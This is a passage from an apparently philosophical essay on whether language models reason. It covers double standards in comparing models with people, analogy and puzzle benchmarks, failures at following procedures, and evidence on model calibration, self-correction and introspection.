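| Definition | Lookup table | Model's direct answer to 226 − 68 | Rejecting 23 by parity | Column addition on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General algorithm | No | No | Only for the narrower question of parity | Yes |
| Form, whatever the content | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Valid steps | Yes, unless we limit what counts as a rule | Depends on the rule we choose | Yes | Yes, if there are no slips |
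| Taking condition | No | No, because machines aren't responsible | Only if the taking can be tacit | Yes |
| Learned imitation | No, if it must extend to new problems | Left open | Left open | Yes |

Only the general-algorithm definition makes D2 true, and it also excludes Jacinta's inference from the doorbell. A defender of D2 could repair it by requiring an algorithm only for tasks that have an efficient one. Jacinta would then be reasoning, because no algorithm could determine from what she knows whether Amit is home. A model that subtracts with heuristics would still not be reasoning, because subtraction has an efficient algorithm. This position is consistent, but it oddly implies that someone who now uses heuristics for a hard integer programming problem is reasoning, and would no longer be if a mathematician discovered an efficient algorithm tomorrow, even if the person never heard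 of the discovery.

It may be better to start with what people do and then ask what else counts as reasoning. Block considers what he would say if people turned out to process information exactly as his table does. He could answer that "intelligence" refers to whatever people's minds do, in which case the table would be intelligent. He thinks he can safely accept this, because common sense and psychology both indicate that people don't work like the table. A defender of D2 can't say the same about heuristic bundles, because people do tally reasons, and their memories of multiplication facts do seem to compete. If "reasoning" refers to whatever people do when they work things out, some heuristic bundles probably count.

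## When unequal treatment of people and models is a double standard

Any of these definitions of reasoning is fair to language models if the person using it applies it to people too. According to the parity argument, critics of the models often don't. That is sometimes true, but some reasonable practices also lead to different verdicts for people and models.

### What a double standard is

A double standard is judging two systems differently on the same evidence without a relevant difference between them. A difference is relevant if it changes how likely a system is to have the ability in question. Suppose two students hand in identical exam answers and the teacher passes only the one she likes. That is a double standard, since her feelings have nothing to do with what the students know. If she fails the other student because she saw him copying, it isn't a double standard, since she has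 evidence beyond the identical answers.

A high standard isn't a double standard if everybody has to meet it. Defining reasoning as carrying out a general algorithm excludes both a model that subtracts with heuristics and Jacinta's inference from the doorbell, so one can object that the definition is too strict, but not that it is unfair to models. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) discusses critics who reserve "real" learning for agents that can justify what they have learned from formal definitions, as a student might when proving a theorem. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk. The critics are applying a double standard if they still say that children learn to walk, but not if they accept this result.

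Fairness can also require testing people and models differently. A researcher can test whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied" by asking it which sentence is better, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank in which comparing probabilities often gave better results, because the model didn't also have to make an explicit judgement about grammar. A psychologist can't read such probabilities out of a person's head, so has to ask. Both tests measure whether the person or model can tell good grammar from bad.

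Unequal verdicts can also come from background knowledge. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a system that can add gets a certain kind of sum wrong 10% of the time, and a system that can't add gets it wrong 80% of the time. We start out 99% sure that an adult can add and 50% sure that an unfamiliar program can. Each then gets one sum wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives these chances that each can add:

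- adult: (0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 0.93
- program: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The mistake counts equally against both, since a system that can't add is eight times as likely to make it as one that can. We stay confident about the adult only because we already knew more about adults. But we have to revise our estimates as new evidence comes in. If the program gets the next three sums right, the same formula raises the probability that it can add from 11% to about 92%, so someone whose estimate stays at 11% is no longer relying on background knowledge.

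### An inflated picture of human thought

The philosopher Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for a bias in which people mistakenly define a mental ability by its human version and also exaggerate how well humans perform. Animals and machines are then held to a standard that people don't meet either. The idea comes from research on animals. In some comparisons, psychologists tested children on a caregiver's lap but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and it was easy to overlook how much the setting helped the children.

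One of Buckner's examples is the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. But Buckner thinks we undercount human experience. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it rather than a single example, because human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner puts the total at tens of thousands of examples. The count is rough, and thousands of views of one toy surely teach less than views of thousands of toys, but the original comparison still looks careless.

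An adult working out 226 − 68 mentally might subtract 70 and add 2. The inflated picture of human reasoning is of an adult who uses the column method. A model with neurons for answers between 150 and 180 seems very strange compared with that picture, but less strange compared with the real adult. The model and the real adult still differ, because the adult's shortcut is exact. An accurate picture of people can therefore support a critic of the models on some points. It is also evidence against defending the models by saying that people are nothing but bundles of heuristics, a deflated picture of human thought that is no better supported than the inflated one.

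### Competence and performance

A student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the subject, and a student who panics can fail despite knowing it. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance from competence. In the 2026 version of their paper, published in *Computational Linguistics*, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. They write that researchers infer both competence from success and incompetence from failure when they study people, but only incompetence from failure when they study language models.

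Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean forgetting that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, it may have to give an explicit verdict on grammar, or it may have too little computation, as when it must answer at once and can't write out its steps. A model can also do extra computation without producing text. They tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, where someone had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer.

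A model may also fail because one mechanism inside it interferes with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). They found that it already had a general algorithm while memorized answers were still causing mistakes. Later in training, the memorized answers disappeared. Other networks contain a general algorithm and a more heuristic one side by side. So finding heuristics in a network doesn't rule out an algorithm next to them, which matters for D1, the premise that a heuristic bundle produces the model's answers. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that an ability so easily disrupted is just a fragile ability, and answer that researchers can isolate the general mechanism and see that it works. That is a good reason to say that the network has the competence, but not that it used the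 general mechanism when memorized answers determined its output.

Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism when critics dismiss a model's success because its method isn't the human one. They imagine a model that learns a general algorithm for addition that differs from the one people use. They think the model is plainly competent at addition, and might even be better at it than people are.

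But Millière and Rathkopf's example is an algorithm, and they still require the model's strategy to be robust and general. So their charge of chauvinism doesn't show that every heuristic bundle is competence. The cues that Qwen3 uses to compare lengths can fail when the lengths are close, and a critic can deny that this is competence without mentioning people. The case for competence is much stronger for the 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for sums, months and weekdays. D2 is the claim that answering from a heuristic bundle is never reasoning. Someone who believes it because people don't add the way Llama does is a chauvinist in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, but someone who believes it because bundles fail on new cases is applying a standard that people can also fail.

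### The keys that the man near the cabinet holds

Two disputes show how much test conditions can matter. One is about sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which one subject and verb ("the man … holds") sit inside another ("the keys … are"). Many linguists regard this nesting as central to human language.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested whether four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, gave a higher probability to the correct form of a verb than to the wrong one. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", for example, the inner verb should be "holds" rather than "hold" because its subject is "man". All four models did worse than chance on the inner verb in sentences like this, where a singular subject comes between two plural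 nouns. When the sentences had no three-word phrase like "near the cabinets", the largest model made almost no mistakes.

That experiment had no human participants. The human results came from *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), an earlier study of Italian by Lakretz and other colleagues. People also made more mistakes on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance. The study's neural network, an older type, made errors that partly resembled theirs.

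Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that this comparison of people and language models on nested sentences was unequal. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the human participants had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested without preparation. Lampinen gave language models a prompt containing a few examples, to stand in for the training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the participants had seen. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière adds that people may also need some experience with the task before they do well on the hardest sentences.

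The examples may have taught the models a trick for this kind of sentence, but the training could have taught people one too, so the original comparison could have the same problem. Lampinen's result removes the gap in performance, but it doesn't show how the models choose the verb. They could still be using a bundle of heuristics that works on deeply nested sentences.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

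If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem like this one, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

But the normal alphabet appears constantly in training text, so a model might succeed through familiarity. A "counterfactual" task is meant to detect this by changing the usual conditions while keeping the logic the same. For example, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked models to do arithmetic in base 9. Scores were mostly better than chance but lower than under normal conditions, which suggests a mixture of general skill and habit. For letter strings, in *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) gave GPT-3 an alphabet in random order,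 starting "x y l k w b f", and increased the distance between letters from one place to two.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They reordered between two and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right and the models 35–49%. People did about as well with an unfamiliar alphabet as with the normal one, while the models did worse. On the hardest problems, people got 26% right and the models 8–20%.

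Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To continue a pattern, the solver must find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. So Webb and colleagues gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It mostly used the code to look up positions. Given that "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", for instance, it found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17 (counting from zero). It then moved the last letter of "k w b f" by two places to get "k w b t".

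With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the roughly 200 people whom Webb and colleagues tested, and without it, much worse. Even with code, its score was modest. It got 20 of 60 problems wrong with letters one place apart, and 30 of 60 with letters two places apart. In 46% of its errors, it followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting them. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, people did the same in 39% of their errors.

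The counting explanation is convincing but probably incomplete. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, which should be enough to solve some of the easiest problems. They also found a similar weakness in puzzles that require less counting, where the solver fills in the missing number in a three-by-three grid. When the gap was at the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81% right, compared with 72% for people. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it seems to have understood the format. When the gap is at the end of the grid, solving the puzzle means continuing a text, which is what language models are mostly trained to do.

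Newer models do far better in the shuffled alphabet. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models the same 1,200 problems. GPT-5.4, at its high effort setting, got 99% right with letters one place apart and 97% with letters two places apart. The earlier human average on the two-place problems was 51.5%, and GLM-5.3 got only 29.5%. This alphabet has been public since 2023, so some models may have seen the problems in training. Long and colleagues tested no other shuffled alphabet and no new people.

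Anyone who took the failures of 2024 as evidence that models don't reason now has to count GPT-5.4's success as evidence that they do, or explain why only failures are informative. And if people can reason by analogy but still miss half of these problems on average, GLM-5.3's low score can't by itself prove that it doesn't reason.

### Gilestro's seven tests

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro (2026), a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, offers a checklist of seven tests for spotting critics whom no evidence could persuade. He compares some arguments about AI with earlier refusals to credit animals with intelligence, and with Thomas Jefferson's refusal to regard Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman who published admired verse in 1773, as a poet. Gilestro stresses that only the form of the argument is similar, not the wrong done.

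| Test | Warning sign | Is one failure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | No evidence would change the critic's mind | Yes |
| Invisible absence | The critic says that something unobservable is missing | Yes |
| Ontological precedence | The verdict follows from what the system is, whatever it does | Yes |
| Consistency | People don't have to meet the same standard | No |
| Goal-post | The criteria change once a system meets them | No |
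| Mechanism | The critic objects to how the system succeeds | No |
| Contamination | Learning from data disqualifies models, but education doesn't disqualify people | No |

For the last four tests, Gilestro looks for a pattern, because a single objection of any of these kinds can be legitimate. For example, a critic can reasonably check whether exam questions were in a model's training data, but cannot reasonably dismiss every result on the grounds that the model learned from data, because people learn too.

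The denial argument passes the falsifiability test, because researchers could find that a model subtracts by a general algorithm. It shows the warning sign in the mechanism test, because it is deliberately about how the model gets 158 and not about the answer. But this can't be a fault in itself, since the objection to Block's giant table of conversations is also entirely about how it produces its sensible replies. Gilestro points out that real models can't be such tables. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is 30 to 100 times less than the text it learned from. This is a good reply to the claim that models are lookup tables, but it doesn't answer the claim that they use heuristics, which take up much less room than a table.

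The remaining test is consistency, which depends more on the critic than on the argument. A critic can consistently say that neither the model nor the adult who rejects 6 × 4 = 23 is reasoning, but it is a double standard to say that only the adult is reasoning without naming a difference between them.

Gilestro's example of inconsistency is a 2025 paper in which Loru and colleagues compared how well six language models and non-experts judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words, and described the people as using "different and less consistent indicators". The wording does look lopsided, but one criticism applies equally to both groups, which is that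 neither checked whether the news was true.

### What the charge leaves open

Like the parity argument in general, the charge of a double standard can remove a reason for denying that models reason, but it can't show that they do. Buckner says that rebutting criticisms of neural networks doesn't establish that the networks are intelligent. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) say the same in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They reject the phrase "just a next-token predictor" because evolution could equally be said to have made people "just next-child producers". They ask for consistent standards and more modesty about human thought, but they make no positive case for thinking in models.

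Critics can also defend some unequal treatment of errors. Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, and people took this as proof that the chatbots understood nothing. Gilestro replies that models process chunks of several letters, so they have no direct access to the spelling, and that people have limits too, such as being unable to calculate 347 × 892 instantly. But when an adult makes a silly mistake, as in the example of the wrong sum, we already know a great deal about what that adult can do. This is true even of strangers, because human brains are built alike and one healthy adult is a good guide to another. Models vary more, and GPT-5.4's score of 97% in the shuffled alphabet would have been a very poor guide to GLM-5.3's.

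This is a good reason to excuse a stranger's mistake more readily than a new model's. It gets weaker as evidence about a particular model builds up, and it never justified treating a single counting mistake as decisive. The kind of mistake also matters, because miscounting letters that one can't see individually is weak evidence about the ability to draw conclusions.

### The exchange in Nature

The most prominent recent version of the parity argument is about general intelligence, of which reasoning is a part. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. Their main methodological point, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we infer other people's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and "the same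 applies to artificial systems." According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three ascending levels: ordinary literacy and conversation; gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, which is more than we ask of most people.

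Chen and colleagues also accuse some critics of bias. They answer the objection that general intelligence requires a body by saying that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, so if controlling a body involves some of those tasks, a critic who mentions bodies is only applying their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence", as if these were the same question.

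The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a stronger reply in the same comments. He argued that we understand intelligence first from our own case, and credit other people with it because we have good reason to think they produce their answers in much the way we do. Part of our evidence is that they are human and don't have a phone. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple is real. If we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes, we would need to look more closely, and doing so wouldn't show a bias against apples.

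Equal behaviour doesn't always deserve an equal verdict, because we may have different background knowledge about people and models. Judging them differently for that reason would be rational even if models turned out to be intelligent. But a shopper who worries that an apple is fake can cut it open, and researchers have begun to examine the internal workings of language models. Gilestro imagines finding an existing language model on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but an unknown origin, and suspects that many people would give it more credit. Gilestro accepts that a system's origin is evidence, and asks how much weight it should keep once we know what is inside. It should keep less, because origin mattered mainly as a clue to the mechanism.

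Maudlin's test also can't be applied without more detail, because it requires models to produce their answers in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, and he doesn't say which similarities matter. Claude's feature for 6 + 9 resembles a fact that people recall, but its rough estimate of the total doesn't resemble any part of the usual human methods. The test is mechanistic chauvinism if every difference counts, but it is close to Millière and Rathkopf's own requirement if only general and reliable mechanisms count.

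*Nature* later published a letter defending the unequal treatment. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes, when only people are. Human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept, so nobody has to prove that people have it, just as nobody has to prove that the first known specimen of a mineral is that mineral. Models are built systems that work by statistical prediction of tokens, and for Vannacci this known mechanism explains their behaviour without reference to understanding. To establish that a machine is intelligent, on this view, one would have to show that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

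People are the reference case for the concept of reasoning, so the same failure can mean different things for people and models. Proof that people in general fail some definition of reasoning usually counts against the definition, whereas proof that models fail it may be a discovery about models. But this doesn't settle which features of human reasoning are essential. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, which can change as researchers learn more, rather than as conditions that every other system must meet.

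Vannacci's other point is weaker. Developers trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict tokens, but nobody could tell from this that it would work out months with the same 28 neurons it uses for sums. Researchers had to look inside the model to discover that, so the training method does not by itself explain the behaviour. And no machine could pass the proposed test, because a complete description of a network's computations accounts for everything it outputs, however intelligent it may be. The same would be true of a complete description of the brain. If neuroscientists produced one, Vannacci would presumably still call people intelligent, in which case having a known mechanism does not rule out intelligence.

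## Control, self-knowledge and explicit procedures: where the comparison fails

A critic can accept that people rely on heuristics and still point to what people can do when a heuristic fails. An adult who doubts that 226 − 68 is 158 can work through the columns on paper. She may have sensed a mistake, she can usually give some account of how she got her answer, and she can subtract prices and ages as well as bare numbers. If models can't do these things, the critic can amend D2 to say that answering from a heuristic bundle isn't reasoning *unless* the system can also notice the bundle's mistakes and switch to a better method.

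### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

The best-known evidence that models lack this fallback comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that become harder as pieces are added but keep the same rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

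On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought matched or outperformed reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As they neared that point, they also wrote less, although they had plenty of room to write more.

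In a further trial, the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, both on Tower of Hanoi and on Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. We would expect clear instructions to help a person who can't solve Tower of Hanoi a lot, so this result is more damaging than the first one.

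The models were also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within the first 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the whole solution for ten, so a system that consistently followed the algorithm would have made at least as many correct moves with twelve.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics quickly found a serious mistake. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, and these have no solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had received zero for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

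Lawsen also argued that long solutions don't fit in the space available. At an estimated ten tokens per move, the list of moves for Tower of Hanoi grows like this:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Apple allowed up to 64,000 tokens, which is enough for eight disks but not for 13. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point against the objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025). Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, but attributes it to the models choosing to cut long answers short.

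*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), a forum post by the AI researcher Lawrence Chan, provides some evidence for this from a partial replication. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct general algorithm, and then print a wrong list of moves without working them out. That explains why the models wrote less on large puzzles, but it explains the failures with eight disks less well, because there the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

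Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time, each time continuing from where it had stopped. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. But on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the same model reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. So length alone doesn't explain the failures or the successes.

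Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they were nearly always right. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics, and Marcus writes in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the comment began as a joke and contained mathematical errors. But other researchers have confirmed the point about River Crossing, and nobody doubts that these models could write the program.

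Whether the program counts as a fallback depends on what the test is for. Shojaee and colleagues compare using it to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. This is a fair reason not to accept the program as proof of understanding, especially since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that a model could have memorized. But someone who writes a program because doing the task by hand would be slow and unreliable has still switched to a dependable method.

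### Would people pass?

Chan's post also makes a version of the parity argument. Chan admits to being almost certain to make an error when writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and would write a script instead. Chan says that, by the Apple paper's logic, this would show a lack of "generalizable reasoning". Marcus replies that people do struggle with such tasks, but that we have every right to expect more of machines, since we built calculators to avoid human errors.

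Marcus's reply is reasonable if the question is whether to trust a model with a long calculation. But it doesn't support the denial argument, because a standard that people also fail can't show that people reason and models don't. Chan's reply also has a gap, because Apple's paper reports no human results and Chan's example uses ten disks, while the models were already failing at eight. A patient adult with instructions and real disks might well manage the 255 moves that eight disks require, because the disks record the current position, while a model has to keep track of it in text. A fair experiment would give people the same written instructions and only pencil and paper, and they might make many mistakes.

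In 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He thought the experiments would be worth repeating. His claim is plausible, but the article includes no test results to support it.

### Following a long list of steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated making a plan from carrying it out. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one or more words at a time. The model only had to look up each number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total after both is −18.

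Nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was failing more than half the time within 15 turns when it had to answer directly. A small error rate is enough to cause this. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and no error ever gets corrected, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

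H = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

If errors are independent, H, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error, is about 69 at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make a model that looked hopeless at long tasks look very capable.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. People usually get better at a task as they repeat it, but these models tended to keep making errors after a record of errors, as one might expect from training to predict text.

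Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These results are the best evidence that writing out its reasoning gives a model a fallback, and they support Bubeck's claim that the Apple results describe a passing stage.

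*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for 15 models with public weights. In a typical procedure, the model had to add two starting numbers, subtract the second from the result, divide that by the second, and so on. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. Accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of just the previous one. Among models that showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first mistake dropped from 89% to 28%. Many outputs skipped steps or never reached an answer.

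Most people would also fail some of these tasks, because they involve long runs of multiplication and division with decimals and no calculator. The study doesn't contradict Bubeck, since it didn't test GPT-5.5 or any later closed model. But it did test large, recent reasoning models such as Kimi K2.5, which lost more than 55 points between the shortest procedures and the longest. In 2026, some models could follow an explicit procedure for a very long time and others still couldn't, so the general claim that "models can't fall back on an algorithm" is false.

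### Noticing that an answer is wrong

A fallback is useful only if something prompts its use, and in people the prompt is often a feeling. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* describes a theory in which people track their confidence as they work on a problem, mostly in the background. Psychologists call this monitoring, and changes in confidence can lead people to change what they are doing.

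Part of the evidence comes from Wim De Neys, who compared problems like the bat and the ball with similar problems on which the intuitive answer is right. As *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* recounts, people were slower and less confident when the intuition was misleading. Brain areas involved in holding back a response were active even in people who gave the wrong answer, so people can partly notice a mistake and still make it.

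The feeling of rightness can also mislead. According to *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, answers that come to mind easily feel more right, and people are then less likely to think again. That works well when easy answers are usually correct, but on the bat-and-ball problem it makes people less likely to correct their mistake. Human monitoring is therefore another heuristic, and a critic who requires models to monitor their own reasoning shouldn't demand that they do it perfectly.

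*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways models can fail at monitoring: poor calibration and poor sensitivity. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy, and sensitive if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that says "80% sure" every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks the sensitivity needed to decide which answers to check or when to fall back on the column method.

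The same overview reports that models have assigned well-calibrated scores to the options in various multiple-choice tests. This counts against the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi's claim, in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), that a model can't know when it is making something up because it can't represent truth at all. But models do much worse when they have to put their confidence into words, and are mostly overconfident. Training on human feedback also made GPT-4's calibration worse, perhaps because such training rewards confident answers.

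*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten models on factual questions and found that their stated confidence was essentially unrelated to their accuracy. Training them to predict their own accuracy substantially strengthened the relationship in every model. In one of the few direct comparisons with people, cited in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), Cash and colleagues found that models also had trouble lowering their confidence after doing badly, a weakness the researchers didn't find in people.

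A sharper test is whether a model knows anything about itself. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer particular questions. They then examined the questions where one model answered yes and another answered no. If models know their own abilities, the one that answered yes should do better. After adjusting for differences in overall ability, they found almost no such tendency. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. That confidence seemed to reflect a shared estimate of which questions are hard for language models in general.

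Mathematics looked like an exception, but only because the reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, since they were looking for an ability to judge without trying. For fallback, though, trying the problem is a good way to find out. People often do the same when asked whether they can solve a puzzle.

Correcting a mistake requires more than spotting it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) took wrong statements, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, and put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which a model's success rate drops when the mistake is in its own answer. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training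 was 64.5%.

So the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five typical datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while datasets written by reasoning models contained many. Training one model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

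Tsui had planted most of these mistakes, and the effect was smaller for the models' own mistakes. When Tsui showed models their own earlier errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Most natural mistakes may therefore come from a lack of knowledge. Still, the effect makes the lack of self-correction look more like a habit that developers can train in or out than a permanent feature of language models. People also see other people's biases more easily than their own, so the difference between people and models here is probably one of degree.

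### Saying how one got the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, but described carrying the 1. This suggests that Claude may not know how it thinks, but psychologists have doubted since at least 1977 that people know how they think either. That year, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that position could have mattered.

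Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices largely by drawing on common ideas about why someone would make them. Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying may have a similar source, since textbooks and websites explain addition that way. Both explanations would be reasonable guesses about how the thing is usually done.

People seem to know more about how they do arithmetic than about why they prefer one pair of stockings to another. Chen and Campbell pointed out that the adults who said they nearly always recalled the answers to small sums had response times that fitted recall better than counting. But Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found in 2001 that instructions hinting at a particular method changed how often adults reported using it. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second graders problems of the form 18 + 5 − 5, which can be solved by ignoring the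 fives. Before they first reported using this shortcut, most of the children who discovered it were already answering too quickly to have done the sums.

People are least accurate when they report quick checks. Campbell and Fugelsang's students hardly ever reported using parity, although other experiments suggest that people use it quite often. Their most common report was that the equation just looked right or wrong. This is vague but more accurate than Claude's answer, because it doesn't claim a procedure that never took place. But if the fast-counting theory of small sums is right, many adults who say they recall the answer to 2 + 3 are sincerely describing the wrong process, as Claude did.

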